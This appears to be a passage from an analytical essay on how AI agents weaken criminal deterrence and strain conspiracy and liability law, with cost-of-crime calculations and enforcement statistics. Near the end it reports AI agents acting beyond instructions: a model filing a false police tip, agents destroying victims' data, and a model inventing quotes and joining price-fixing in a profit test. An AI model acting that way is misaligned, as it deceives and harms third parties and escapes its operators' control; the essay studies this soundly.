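Even with a fixed penalty, a repeat offender's overall risk of conviction grows with each offence. If each offence has a chance p of leading to conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for the risk that at least one of n accomplices talks. Stigler adds that police get to know an offender's habits, which raises p for his later crimes. He concludes that a criminal has a strong incentive to make only a few attempts, each for a very large sum.

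In Stigler's account, a criminal commits crimes one at a time, but an operator with AI agents can commit several at once, which makes a great difference to deterrence.

### One after another, or all at once

In this illustration, each local operation brings in $100 and carries a 0.1% chance of the operator's arrest. The penalty is equivalent to losing $200,000, however many operations he has carried out. He keeps the proceeds even if he is arrested, and the risks are independent. A single operation has an expected penalty of $200, so it doesn't pay.

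First, let him plan N operations and carry them out one after another until he finishes or police arrest him. He reaches the second operation only if the first did not lead to arrest, which has a 99.9% chance, and the third only if neither of the first two did. The average number he carries out is

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^(N−1) = (1 − 0.999^N) / 0.001.

Suppose an offender plans N operations. Each one earns him $100 and carries a 0.1% chance of arrest, which would end his operations and bring a $200,000 penalty. The chance that police arrest him at some point is 1 − 0.999^N, so his expected penalty is $200,000 × (1 − 0.999^N). His expected gain is $100,000 × (1 − 0.999^N), which is half the expected penalty however many operations he plans.

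Now let him run all N at once. His chance of arrest is the same as before, and so is his expected penalty. But by the time police arrest him, every operation is over, so his gain is $100 × N. The gain has no limit, while the expected penalty can never exceed $200,000. Setting the two equal,

100 × N = 200,000 × (1 − 0.999^N),

gives N of about 1,594. Above that, crime pays.

| Operations planned | Chance of arrest | Expected penalty | Expected gain, one after another | Gain, all at once |
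|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $19,000 | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $126,500 | $63,200 | $100,000 |
| 1,600 | 80% | $159,700 | $79,800 | $160,000 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | $198,700 | $99,300 | $500,000 |

Running many operations at the same time defeats the threat of punishment, because an arrest no longer prevents any of the crimes. Large numbers alone don't defeat it, since no number of operations is enough in the first version. In the last row, the operator is almost certain to go to prison but still comes out $300,000 ahead. Nagin's evidence favours certainty of punishment, but even near-certain punishment doesn't deter if it is too small for the whole campaign.

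An operator's expected loss is largest in the middle of the table, at around $31,000 for a campaign of about 700 operations. Someone who does this calculation would either stay out of crime or run a very large campaign. The illegal businesses Reuter studied, by contrast, had good reasons to stay small.

Arrests take time, so most campaigns fall between the two versions. Suppose the operator carries out r operations a day and continues until police arrest him, D days after the operation that exposes him. On average, that is the 1,000th operation, and he completes another r × D before the arrest. His average gain is $100 × (1,000 + r × D), and his penalty is $200,000. He therefore profits on average if he completes more than 1,000 operations during the delay. If police take 100 days, he needs more than ten operations a day, which a person could manage without help. If they take one day, he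 needs more than 1,000, which probably requires agents.

This gives the police a reason to act quickly even against offenders who don't care whether they go to prison sooner or later. Nagin notes that researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure.

The assumption of independent risks matters too. If every operation ran through the same server, and only a mistake on that server could expose the operator, his chance of arrest might stay at 0.1% for the whole campaign. He would then come out ahead with three operations. But a bigger campaign gives investigators more cases to compare, which could raise the risk of each operation well above 0.1%.

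### Taking the money back

The operator in the example keeps his takings after his arrest. If the court confiscates all of them and also imposes the fixed penalty, he keeps the money only if he avoids arrest. His expected takings are then $100 × N × 0.999^N. They peak at about $36,800, at around 1,000 operations, where the expected penalty is $126,500. The campaign does not pay at any size. A fine of $100 for each operation would have the same effect if he could pay it.

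Partial confiscation only moves the threshold. In the next table, the first column changes one assumption of the simultaneous version at a time.

| What happens to the money | Operations needed before the campaign pays |
|---|---|
| The operator keeps it all | about 1,600 |
| Court takes 3% after an arrest | about 1,660 |
| Court takes half after an arrest | about 3,800 |
| Banks freeze 58% before cash-out | about 4,700 |
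| Court takes 90% after an arrest | about 20,000 |
| Court takes everything after an arrest | never pays |

In the Black Axe case, Spanish police froze or found roughly 3% of what the victims lost. Confiscation at that rate hardly affects whether the crime is worth the risk. To deter an operator who can run 20,000 operations, a court has to recover more than 90% of what he took.

Prison terms can't keep rising with the number of victims, because nobody can serve more than one lifetime. Findikoglu's thefts were about twenty times as large as those of his New York crew of cashers, but his prison sentence was only three or four times as long as those two of them received. The order to repay $55 million did grow with the crime, but such an order deters a future operator only if he expects the authorities to find the money.

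Stopping money before criminals cash out is more promising, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. Security Point Break reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. But the frozen money was less than 4% of that year's reported losses from online fraud, which were $17.7 billion according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

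The team's average case involved nearly $300,000. A company that loses that much in one transfer is likely to notice and call its bank, while someone who loses $400 may not notice until the money is gone. Freezing 58% of a campaign's small payments would nearly triple the number of operations an operator needs, but these figures are no evidence that banks can do this yet.

### How many offenders face punishment?

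Official figures from England and Wales give some idea of how strong the threat is in practice.

| Offence | Year to March | Share leading to a charge or summons |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | 2025 | 0.1% |
| Fraud | 2025 | 0.5% |
| Theft | 2026 | 9.1% |
| Robbery | 2026 | 10.5% |

The figures for theft and robbery come from the Home Office's latest bulletin. Those for fraud and computer misuse, which covers hacking, come from its last full set. Police recorded 55,576 computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025, 36% more than the year before, but the number charged fell from 147 to 61. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because fraud and hacking charges often relate to offences from earlier years. The Metropolitan Police's figures were also incomplete, so the true rates are probably a little higher. Counting methods are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

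Most fraud victims never report the crime, so offenders face a lower risk of punishment than figures based on reported crime suggest. In the year to September 2025, courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026-2029* (2026). A household survey estimated more than four million frauds against individuals in the same period, or about 1,100 for each person sentenced. Including frauds against businesses would lower the sentencing rate further.

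By Becker's rule, at that rate a £400 fraud is worth committing unless the offender would find the punishment at least as bad as losing £440,000. The rate happens to be close to the 0.1% in the example above, but it doesn't directly measure the same thing, because one convicted person may have committed hundreds of frauds, and clumsy local offenders probably face a much higher risk than skilled ones abroad.

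The threat of punishment for fraud weakened before AI agents became useful. The National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud* reports that fraud charges fell from 6,402 in 2017 to 4,816 in 2022, while the estimated number of frauds against individuals rose by 12%. Charges fell to 3,699 in the year to March 2024, then rose to 5,530 the next year. The Office for National Statistics estimates that frauds rose by 11% to 4.5 million in the year to June 2026, and computer misuse incidents by 23% to 817,000. Computer misuse was still less than half its 2017 level. These estimates don't show how many of the crimes involved AI.

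Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment depends on the separate chances of arrest, charge and conviction. In English fraud cases, the chance of conviction after prosecution is fairly high, at about 82%, but the chances of getting through the earlier stages are low. In the year to March 2025, police closed 13,026 fraud cases because the evidence was not good enough, even though they had a suspect and the victim wanted to go ahead. That was more than twice the number of charges. So even when police identify the person operating an AI agent, they may still lack the evidence to charge them.

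Fraud cases also take more than 626 days on average to reach a charge, compared with 80 for crime in general. The Home Office blames this partly on outdated law and the growing amount of digital evidence. It plans to let judges try the most complex frauds without a jury. The barrister Jonathan Fisher lists overseas offenders among the challenges in *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences* (2026), a letter about his report to the government. He also warns that fraud could come to make up half of all crime.

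Civil courts offer a quicker but milder penalty. One online retailer won 590 claims against people who had cheated it with false returns. By the time the Home Office published its strategy, 438 of the cases were closed and the customers had paid £271,000, or about £620 each. This fits Nagin's advice to make punishment more certain rather than more severe. However, the retailer presumably knew where to send the claims, and it would have found it much harder to sue an operator who had used other people's names.

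Punishment is also rare for people who help criminals cash out. *The policy construction of illegal markets* puts money-laundering convictions in the United States at barely 1,000 a year, although many tens of thousands of people probably launder significant amounts. If 50,000 people do, each has about a one in 50 chance of conviction in a given year.

### When cases outnumber investigators

The chance of arrest for each operation, assumed constant so far, falls in practice when crime grows faster than the police. If police can investigate 100 cases and receive 200, each case has a 50% chance of being investigated. If they receive 2,000, the chance is 5%. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2009) describes how offending can "swamp" enforcement in this way. As people learn that they will probably get away with it, more of them offend, which lowers the chance of investigation further.

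Kleiman's 2009 Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* describes two people, Al and Bob, who must each decide whether to obey a rule. Obeying costs $10 and the penalty for breaking the rule is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If only Al breaks the rule, he pays $15, so he would do better to obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished and expects to pay $7.50, less than the $10 cost of obeying. Both therefore break the rule, and one is punished. If the authorities could punish both, both would obey and neither would be punished.

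A criminal without AI agents needs other people's help to overwhelm the police, but an operator with agents can do it alone. If the police can investigate only 100 of his crimes, and each investigation has an independent 1% chance of leading to him, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, whether he has committed 200 crimes or 20,000. Once the police are at capacity, he can make more money from further crimes without increasing his risk of being caught.

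In Becker's model, the number of cases police and courts clear is p × O, where p is the probability that an offence leads to a conviction and O is the number of offences. If agents multiply O by ten, keeping p constant takes ten times as many successful investigations. Few governments would pay to hire enough staff to do that for $400 thefts.

#### Linking cases restores capacity

Police can investigate 2,000 crimes as ten campaigns if ten operators committed them all and analysts can link the cases. Without those links, a force that investigates 100 cases at random looks at about ten from each operator. If each investigation has a 1% chance of success, the force has less than a 10% chance of finding any given operator. With the links, the same force can investigate all ten campaigns, even if each takes ten times as much work as an ordinary case. Investigators can also compare records from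 200 victims in each campaign, which should make success much more likely than 1%.

If a campaign is still running, an arrest ends all of it. The seven arrests at the Latvian SIM farm stopped a service that investigators had tied to 3,200 frauds. When a campaign is over in one night, an arrest can only prevent the next one. Linking cases can greatly raise the chance of arrest, but police still have to reach the money to recover the gains from a simultaneous campaign.

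#### Choosing whom to pursue first

Kleiman proposes a cheaper remedy than extra police. The authorities announce that if Al and Bob both break a rule, they will punish Al. Al therefore obeys. Bob then faces certain punishment if he breaks the rule, so he obeys too. In principle, this works for any number of people, as long as each would rather obey than be punished. In the practical version, which Kleiman calls dynamic concentration, police focus on one group or place until offending there falls, then move to the next.

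*Strategic Enforcement*, a law review article, proposes a similar approach in which police pursue the worst offenders first. Others then scale down to avoid standing out, until they reach a level the authorities are willing to ignore. This would counter the incentive to run very large campaigns. But police can rank operators by size only after linking their cases, and an operator could hide a campaign's size by splitting it into several that appear separate.

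The threat in Kleiman's example works because Al knows the authorities can find him. Operators who think nobody knows who they are have no reason to care about their place in the line. Concentrating enforcement may therefore work better against SIM farms, hosting companies and money launderers, which need customers and are easier to find, than against the operators who use them.

### When there is nobody to inform

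Prosecutors often build a case against the head of a criminal group by offering its junior members shorter sentences, which is why Reuter saw employees as a threat to their boss. An operator who uses AI agents instead of accomplices has no junior members who could take such a deal.

Suppose police have a 20% chance of tracing an operator through technical records and, independently, a 50% chance of reaching him through an accomplice who informs on him. His overall chance of being caught is then 60%, but it falls to 20% if he has no accomplices. If the penalty is equivalent to losing $200,000, the expected penalty falls from $120,000 to $40,000. Courts would have to triple the sentence to restore it if the chance of capture stayed at 20%. Nagin's evidence suggests that longer sentences would be a poor substitute for a higher chance of capture.

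The threat of prison also used to affect everyone the operator tried to recruit. Some people refused, and the rest wanted payment for the risk. If 50 accomplices each face an expected penalty worth $2,000, they will want a total of at least $100,000 on top of their ordinary pay. Replacing 45 of them with agents saves the operator $90,000 of that and reduces the number of people the threat can deter, including the operator, from 51 to six.

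This loss matters less when the agents leave good records. Logs avoid the problems of accomplices who forget, ask for a deal or change their story in court. In the card thefts of 2026, investigators learned more from the operators' own servers than they could have from most accomplices. But investigators have to find the logs before the operator deletes them, whereas an accomplice can come forward voluntarily. Logs also add to the digital evidence that already slows fraud cases. Analysts take months to work out from 260 sessions of an agent's activity what a witness might explain in an afternoon.

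Prosecutors can still bargain with the operator himself, as they did with Filion over his hoax calls. An operator who works alone may also be able to inform on whoever sold him phone numbers, stolen cards or bank accounts. Any taskers he hired can inform on him, although they may know only an account name.

With fewer people to arrest, a case may at least be cheaper to bring. Prosecutors needed several rounds of indictments to deal with the New York cashers alone. If one person ran the whole campaign, they have one defendant, and his conviction leaves no crew to carry on without him. (The next section covers what they can charge him with.)

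### Operators abroad

An operator whom police can't reach doesn't need to run every operation at once. If working from abroad cuts the chance of arrest per operation from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected penalty falls from $200 to $20. Each operation then makes an average profit of $80, even if he runs them one after another. In this example, such operations break even when the chance of arrest is 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000 operations. Simultaneous campaigns therefore make the most difference to people who are within reach of the police and used to have good reason to fear them.

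Many of the people who defraud British victims live abroad, and the threat of a British prison probably did little to deter them long before they had AI agents. Agents may increase the number of frauds these people commit, but probably not by weakening deterrence.

Cooperation between countries can create a threat of punishment. In Operation Serengeti 2.0, investigators from Britain and 18 African countries arrested more than 1,200 people across Africa and recovered $97.4 million. The Home Office counts nearly 88,000 victims, or about 73 for each arrest. The recovered money comes to roughly $1,100 per victim, but the Home Office's strategy doesn't give the victims' total losses, so it is hard to judge how much the suspects had left. It also doesn't give the number of people convicted.

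Operators who are safe at home can also be arrested when they travel, as Findikoglu was in Frankfurt. They can avoid this by staying in a country that won't extradite them. That is a real restriction for someone who has just made $40 million, but a smaller one for someone who makes a modest living from $400 thefts and had no plans to leave.

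## Who can be charged when one person acts with machines and unwitting helpers?

A person who uses software to commit a crime is guilty of it, much as if he had done the work himself. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that criminal liability normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. An operator who tells an agent to phone people and pose as their bank meets both requirements, and he can't escape liability by blaming the agent, because it is his tool. Under US federal law, each fraud by phone or internet carries up to 20 years in prison, so a prosecutor who can prove even a few calls can seek a long sentence.

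Legislators and judges designed some charges to give prosecutors extra powers against people who commit crimes together. A lone operator with fifty AI agents may fall outside these charges, even if he does as much harm as a gang of fifty.

### Why an agent can't be a conspirator

Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing to commit another crime. Prosecutors usually also have to show that somebody took a step towards carrying it out, but buying supplies at a hardware shop can be enough.

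The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #12* (2017) compares the two versions of conspiracy law that American states use. The older, two-sided version requires at least two people to actually agree and intend the crime. The one-sided version comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for states. It requires only that the defendant agree and believe that another person has agreed too. Most states now use the one-sided version, while federal law and Washington, D.C. keep the two-sided one.

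| The defendant agrees with | Two-sided rule | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| An accomplice who means it | Conspiracy | Conspiracy |
| An undercover officer who is pretending | No conspiracy | Conspiracy |
| A tasker who doesn't know about the crime | No conspiracy | Probably none |
| An agent he knows to be software | No conspiracy | No conspiracy |
| An agent he takes for a person | No conspiracy | Probably conspiracy |

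The last three rows are inferences from the rules, not decided cases. The one-sided rule doesn't seem to cover agents. It requires only the defendant to mean what he says, but the Model Penal Code still requires an agreement with "another person", which it defines as a human being or, where relevant, a company or association. An operator who knows he is typing instructions into a program doesn't believe that any such person has agreed. Even an agreement with a company may not be enough. In the English case *R v McDonnell* (1966), the judge ruled that a man who ran a company alone could not conspire with it, since only one mind was involved.

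The one-sided rule is more likely to apply to the people an AI agent recruits. Someone who agrees online to burn down a warehouse, thinking he is writing to a gangster, could be guilty of conspiracy even if he has only dealt with software.

An operator who uses an AI agent to recruit people may also be part of an ordinary conspiracy. If he tells the agent to find an arsonist and it finds one, he and the arsonist have arguably agreed through the agent, as they might through a messenger. They don't need to have met, because courts in Washington, D.C. have long held that conspirators don't have to know who all the others are. Prosecutors therefore lose the conspiracy charge when agents replace human accomplices, but probably keep it when agents only recruit them.

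The usual reason for punishing conspiracy separately is that groups are more dangerous than individuals. Courts that favour the two-sided rule point out that an officer who only pretends to agree adds none of that danger. He doesn't make the crime more likely to succeed, keep a criminal enterprise going, teach anyone criminal methods or make the crime harder to detect. An AI agent can at least make a crime more likely to succeed and keep a criminal enterprise going, and a campaign it runs across hundreds of towns may also be harder to detect. So an operator with agents can create much of the danger that justifies a conspiracy charge without the second person the charge requires.

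### What prosecutors lose

Losing the conspiracy charge would matter most to police who want to stop a crime before it happens. They can arrest conspirators as soon as there is an agreement and a small step towards the crime, whereas attempt requires a "substantial step". *Conspiracy, Really?* (Ingram, 2025) repeats Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of two people who agree to murder a man fifty miles away, which could be a conspiracy but not yet an attempt.

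Police have to wait longer to arrest a lone operator, and waiting is riskier because agents may finish a campaign in one night. However, Ingram notes that most conspiracies come to light only after someone has at least attempted the crime. Earlier arrests usually depend on surveillance or an informer, and an operator without accomplices has nobody to inform on him.

Under the *Pinkerton* rule, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case, a conspirator can also be guilty of any foreseeable crime that another conspirator commits to further the plan. Prosecutors hardly need this rule against a lone operator, because they can already treat what he told his agents to do as his own act.

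A conspiracy charge can add to the sentence, because courts can usually punish the agreement and the completed crime separately. In Washington, D.C., the maximum for conspiracy is generally five years, or 15 for conspiracy to commit a violent crime. The added years matter less to an operator who already faces up to 20 years for each of several thousand frauds.

A conspiracy charge also lets prosecutors hold the trial wherever any conspirator took a step in the scheme, try everyone together and use one member's statements against the rest. Even without a conspiracy charge, federal law lets them bring an online fraud case where the crime began, continued or ended. Prosecutors can also use an operator's typed instructions against him, because they are his own statements.

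#### The sentencing increase for leaders

Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which assign each offence a level. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* adds four levels for the leader of a crime with five or more participants. For a first offender at level 20, that raises the recommended range from 33–41 months to 51–63 months.

A participant has to be a person who is criminally responsible for the offence. AI agents and couriers who do not know what they are carrying therefore do not count as participants, however many of them there are.

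The increase also applies if the crime was "otherwise extensive", and judges may count outsiders who helped unknowingly when deciding whether it was. The manual gives the example of a fraud with three participants and many such outsiders. But the defendant must still have led at least one other participant. An operator with forty unwitting couriers could therefore get the four-level increase only if he also had a knowing accomplice. If he replaced his last accomplice with an AI agent, he would cut about a year and a half from the range in the example.

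The guidelines also recommend longer sentences for fraud as the losses grow, whether people or software did the work, though judges can depart from them. A legislature could go further and tie penalties to the number of victims, which would cover large campaigns without treating software as a person.

#### Is conspiracy charged too widely already?

The loss looks smaller if prosecutors overuse the conspiracy charge, as Ingram argues they do. Ingram's example is a young man called Bridges, who got into an argument at a sixteenth birthday party in New Jersey. He left and came back with two acquaintances for a fistfight, and the acquaintances brought guns. Shots fired into the crowd killed a bystander. Bridges had only used his fists, but prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and, through the *Pinkerton* rule, with murder. He got life in prison, with no chance of parole for 30 years.

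Ingram would limit conspiracy to crimes that involve substantial planning and organisation. For other group crimes, he argues, prosecutors could make do with the laws on attempt, solicitation (asking someone to commit a crime) and accomplices. They could also use the federal racketeering law, RICO, against criminal organisations. He points out that France, Germany, Italy and Poland manage without a general crime of conspiracy.

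But most of these substitutes don't fit a lone operator. Solicitation and accomplice liability each require another person, and racketeering law requires an organisation distinct from the defendant. Prosecutors are left with attempt and any crimes the operator has completed.

Ingram would also keep the conspiracy charge for crimes with a division of labour, a hierarchy and long preparation. The card thefts of 2026 fit that description much better than a fight at a party does, although software did the work. His argument shows that prosecutors could give up the charge in petty cases, where few people would bother to use agents. In large campaigns, losing the charge is tolerable mainly because the operator is already guilty of every crime he completes.

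Ingram also discusses a defence of conspiracy law by the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who argues that the law makes criminal groups less efficient. People who fear that a colleague will testify trust each other less and share less information. The law can't have this effect on a team of AI agents, which can share everything with each other.

### Helpers who don't know

An operator who uses an unwitting tasker is in much the same legal position as one who uses software. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets an unknowing person to carry out a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself. Krook's example is the old English case of Saunders and Archer, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes another person to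 do a criminal act.

If an AI agent sends an unwitting courier to collect a victim's savings, the operator is responsible for the collection, even if he never knew the courier's name. The doctrine also covers helpers who are too young to be guilty, which in England means under ten, so a gang that hires such a child is responsible for what the child does.

The tasker's guilt depends on what he knew. To be guilty under English law, a helper must "at least know the essential matters" that make up the crime. Krook imagines a bank robber whose AI agent hires one person to rent a van and another to train the robber to use firearms. The person who rents the van probably suspects nothing. The firearms instructor is also innocent, unless the agent mentions the bank robbery.

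Deliberately avoiding the truth can legally count as knowing it. A man who collects one envelope for a foreign company he found online may honestly believe that it holds documents. If he collects ten, each from a different frightened pensioner, a jury may not believe that he still thought so.

An AI agent can divide a crime into errands so small that almost none of the people who carry them out are guilty of anything. Prosecutors then have fewer people to charge, but their witnesses may be more credible. A courier who did nothing wrong has no need to bargain for a shorter sentence, so a defence lawyer can't accuse her of lying to get one. However, she may know little about the agent's operator.

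### How wide is the responsibility gap?

Krook argues that crimes organised by agents leave a "responsibility gap", in which there is a victim but nobody to hold responsible. His paper sets out three main scenarios:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to reach it.
- The user is anonymous, so nobody knows what he intended.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and they hire taskers who may not know about it.

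He later adds an ordinary criminal user and a group of users, which makes five scenarios. For each, he considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker are liable. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, no liability in nine, and liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten. He concludes that the law needs reform.

The count overstates the responsibility gap. Five of the nine are the agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario. A crime also doesn't need four guilty parties. If a burglar works alone, the innocence of the shop that sold him the crowbar doesn't create a responsibility gap. The useful test is whether at least one person is liable in each scenario.

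In the third scenario, the operator is liable because he sets out to commit a crime, whether he uses one agent or a dozen, as Krook accepts. In all four 2026 hacking campaigns described earlier, an operator chose the targets, at least in outline, so the liability gap was narrow.

#### When an agent goes further than its orders

The answer is less clear if the operator orders one crime and the agent commits a worse one. In one of the card thefts, the agents destroyed some of the victims' data while cleaning up. US computer crime law can cover this, because it punishes people who intentionally break into a computer and cause damage and loss, even if they didn't intend the damage.

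Other crimes require the offender to intend the harm, or at least to know that he is risking it. Suppose an operator orders a telephone fraud, and his AI agent threatens to kill a victim who refuses to pay. Krook compares the operator to a gang member whose accomplice goes beyond the plan, and suggests that he would be liable for a similar but more serious crime if he foresaw that it might happen. This relies on an older English rule that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016), which held that foresight is only evidence of intent.

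If courts followed that comparison, a prosecutor would have to persuade the jury that the operator meant the agent to make threats if necessary. An instruction to get the money "whatever it takes" would help the prosecution, while an instruction never to threaten anyone would help the defence. In this respect the gap may be a little wider than Krook suggests.

#### When nobody can find the operator

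An anonymous operator who orders a crime is just as guilty as one who uses his own name. The police have to find out who he is and what he told the agent, and making more people liable won't help them do that and could even distract them. Krook warns that police may look for ways to blame the taskers, because nobody else can be identified. A courier who showed her face to a doorbell camera is far easier to arrest than an operator abroad.

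### Crimes that nobody ordered

The gap in liability is widest when an agent does something criminal that no person wanted. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam.

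A person who knowingly sent that tip could have been charged with making a false report. But according to the published account, nobody at Anthropic told the model to send it, and the law does not recognize the model as having a guilty mind, so there may be no criminal to charge. That result is tolerable when the tip went into a spam folder, but the same reasoning would apply if it had sent armed officers to somebody's house.

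The police also called it "unacceptable" that it took two months for anyone to detect and report what had happened. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Experiments suggest that commercial pressure could produce more serious cases. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated companies to run and told them to make money. The companies often went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent picks and how often, and that the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. They repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of them altered to stop refusing requests. Because this was a simulation with harmful options easily available, the results are weak evidence of how often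 a real business's agent would break the law.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a similar contest, in which the models were instructed only to earn more than each other. Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible breach of US competition law. The models could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply, and nobody stepped in.

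Price-fixing is a particularly hard case because it is a kind of conspiracy and requires an agreement between separate businesses. If two companies' AI agents fix a price and no human at either company knows, it is unclear whether the companies have agreed to anything.

A company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit on the job if they act at least partly to benefit it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who builds a company out of AI agents instead of hiring people, and notes that it would be hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents do on their own. If courts don't treat agents like employees, replacing staff with agents could reduce a company's exposure to criminal charges.

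### Who should answer for an agent?

Under existing law, a person who consciously ignores a serious risk can be criminally reckless even if they did not intend the harm. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted her of murder, although she had not wanted anybody to die. Someone who keeps running an agent after it has repeatedly broken the law might also be reckless, although the charge would depend on the harm.

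The first incident is harder to punish. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

#### Users and taskers

Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent or carelessness. He compares this to an English law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable for an animal that escapes. He also considers a new offence of jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

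Strict liability would give honest users a reason to supervise their agents. It would add little against an operator who intended the crime, because he is already guilty. A jailbreaking offence could let prosecutors charge such an operator before he has done enough to be guilty of an attempt. But it could also expose researchers who test safeguards to prosecution, and it would not cover anyone who downloads an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

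Krook thinks taskers may come to owe a duty of care when they work for agents, such as checking before they accept a huge transfer of money. That seems reasonable, but he also proposes strict liability for taskers where the risks are common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with innocent agency. A court could then convict a courier whom an operator had deceived, and the courier would usually be the poorest and least informed person involved.

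#### The agent itself

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024), in *"Hard AI Crime"*, propose deterring the AI system itself. They accept that nobody can meaningfully blame an AI system, so they would leave criminal law unchanged and build a separate system of sanctions. They apply the economic theory of crime to software that weighs benefits against drawbacks.

The threat of a penalty could deter an AI agent better than it deters people, who often misjudge their chances of being caught. But by Becker's rule, the agent would still break the law whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. Someone would also have to build the agent to respond to penalties, and an operator who wants crimes committed has no reason to choose such a model.

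Krook objects that it is unclear what a court would punish. If it shut down one copy of an agent, the user could start another, and if it shut down the whole model, it would penalise millions of people whose copies had done nothing wrong. As an alternative, he discusses tying every agent to an identified person or to a company-like body that can pay fines.

#### Developers

A developer that knows some of its customers are criminals isn't usually their accomplice. Just Security contrasts FedEx, which prosecutors accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, with Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Backpage's staff edited advertisements to hide that they were for prostitution, and several executives went to prison or pleaded guilty. By this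 comparison, a company that offers a general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, while someone who sells fraudsters a model stripped of its safeguards looks more like Backpage.

Negligence is the other route. In one common formula, a developer is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs B when the chance of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L, is greater:

P × L > B.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should have added the safeguard. But a victim has to show that the developer could have foreseen a risk of about that size, which is hard if no agent has done anything similar before.

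Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't need to know P. The developer pays for the harm either way, so it has a reason to estimate the risk and add the safeguard. But it also pays for harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented. Krook supports strict liability for developers when their agents create risks to society as a whole. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law does, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to find one guilty executive.

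In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That could cover a case like the false police tip, but such liability usually means paying compensation, and a message in a spam folder causes little loss. The Act would be less useful against a developer abroad, or when nobody can tell which model an operator used.

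As of December 4, 2026, the act was only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they could not apply before June 2028.
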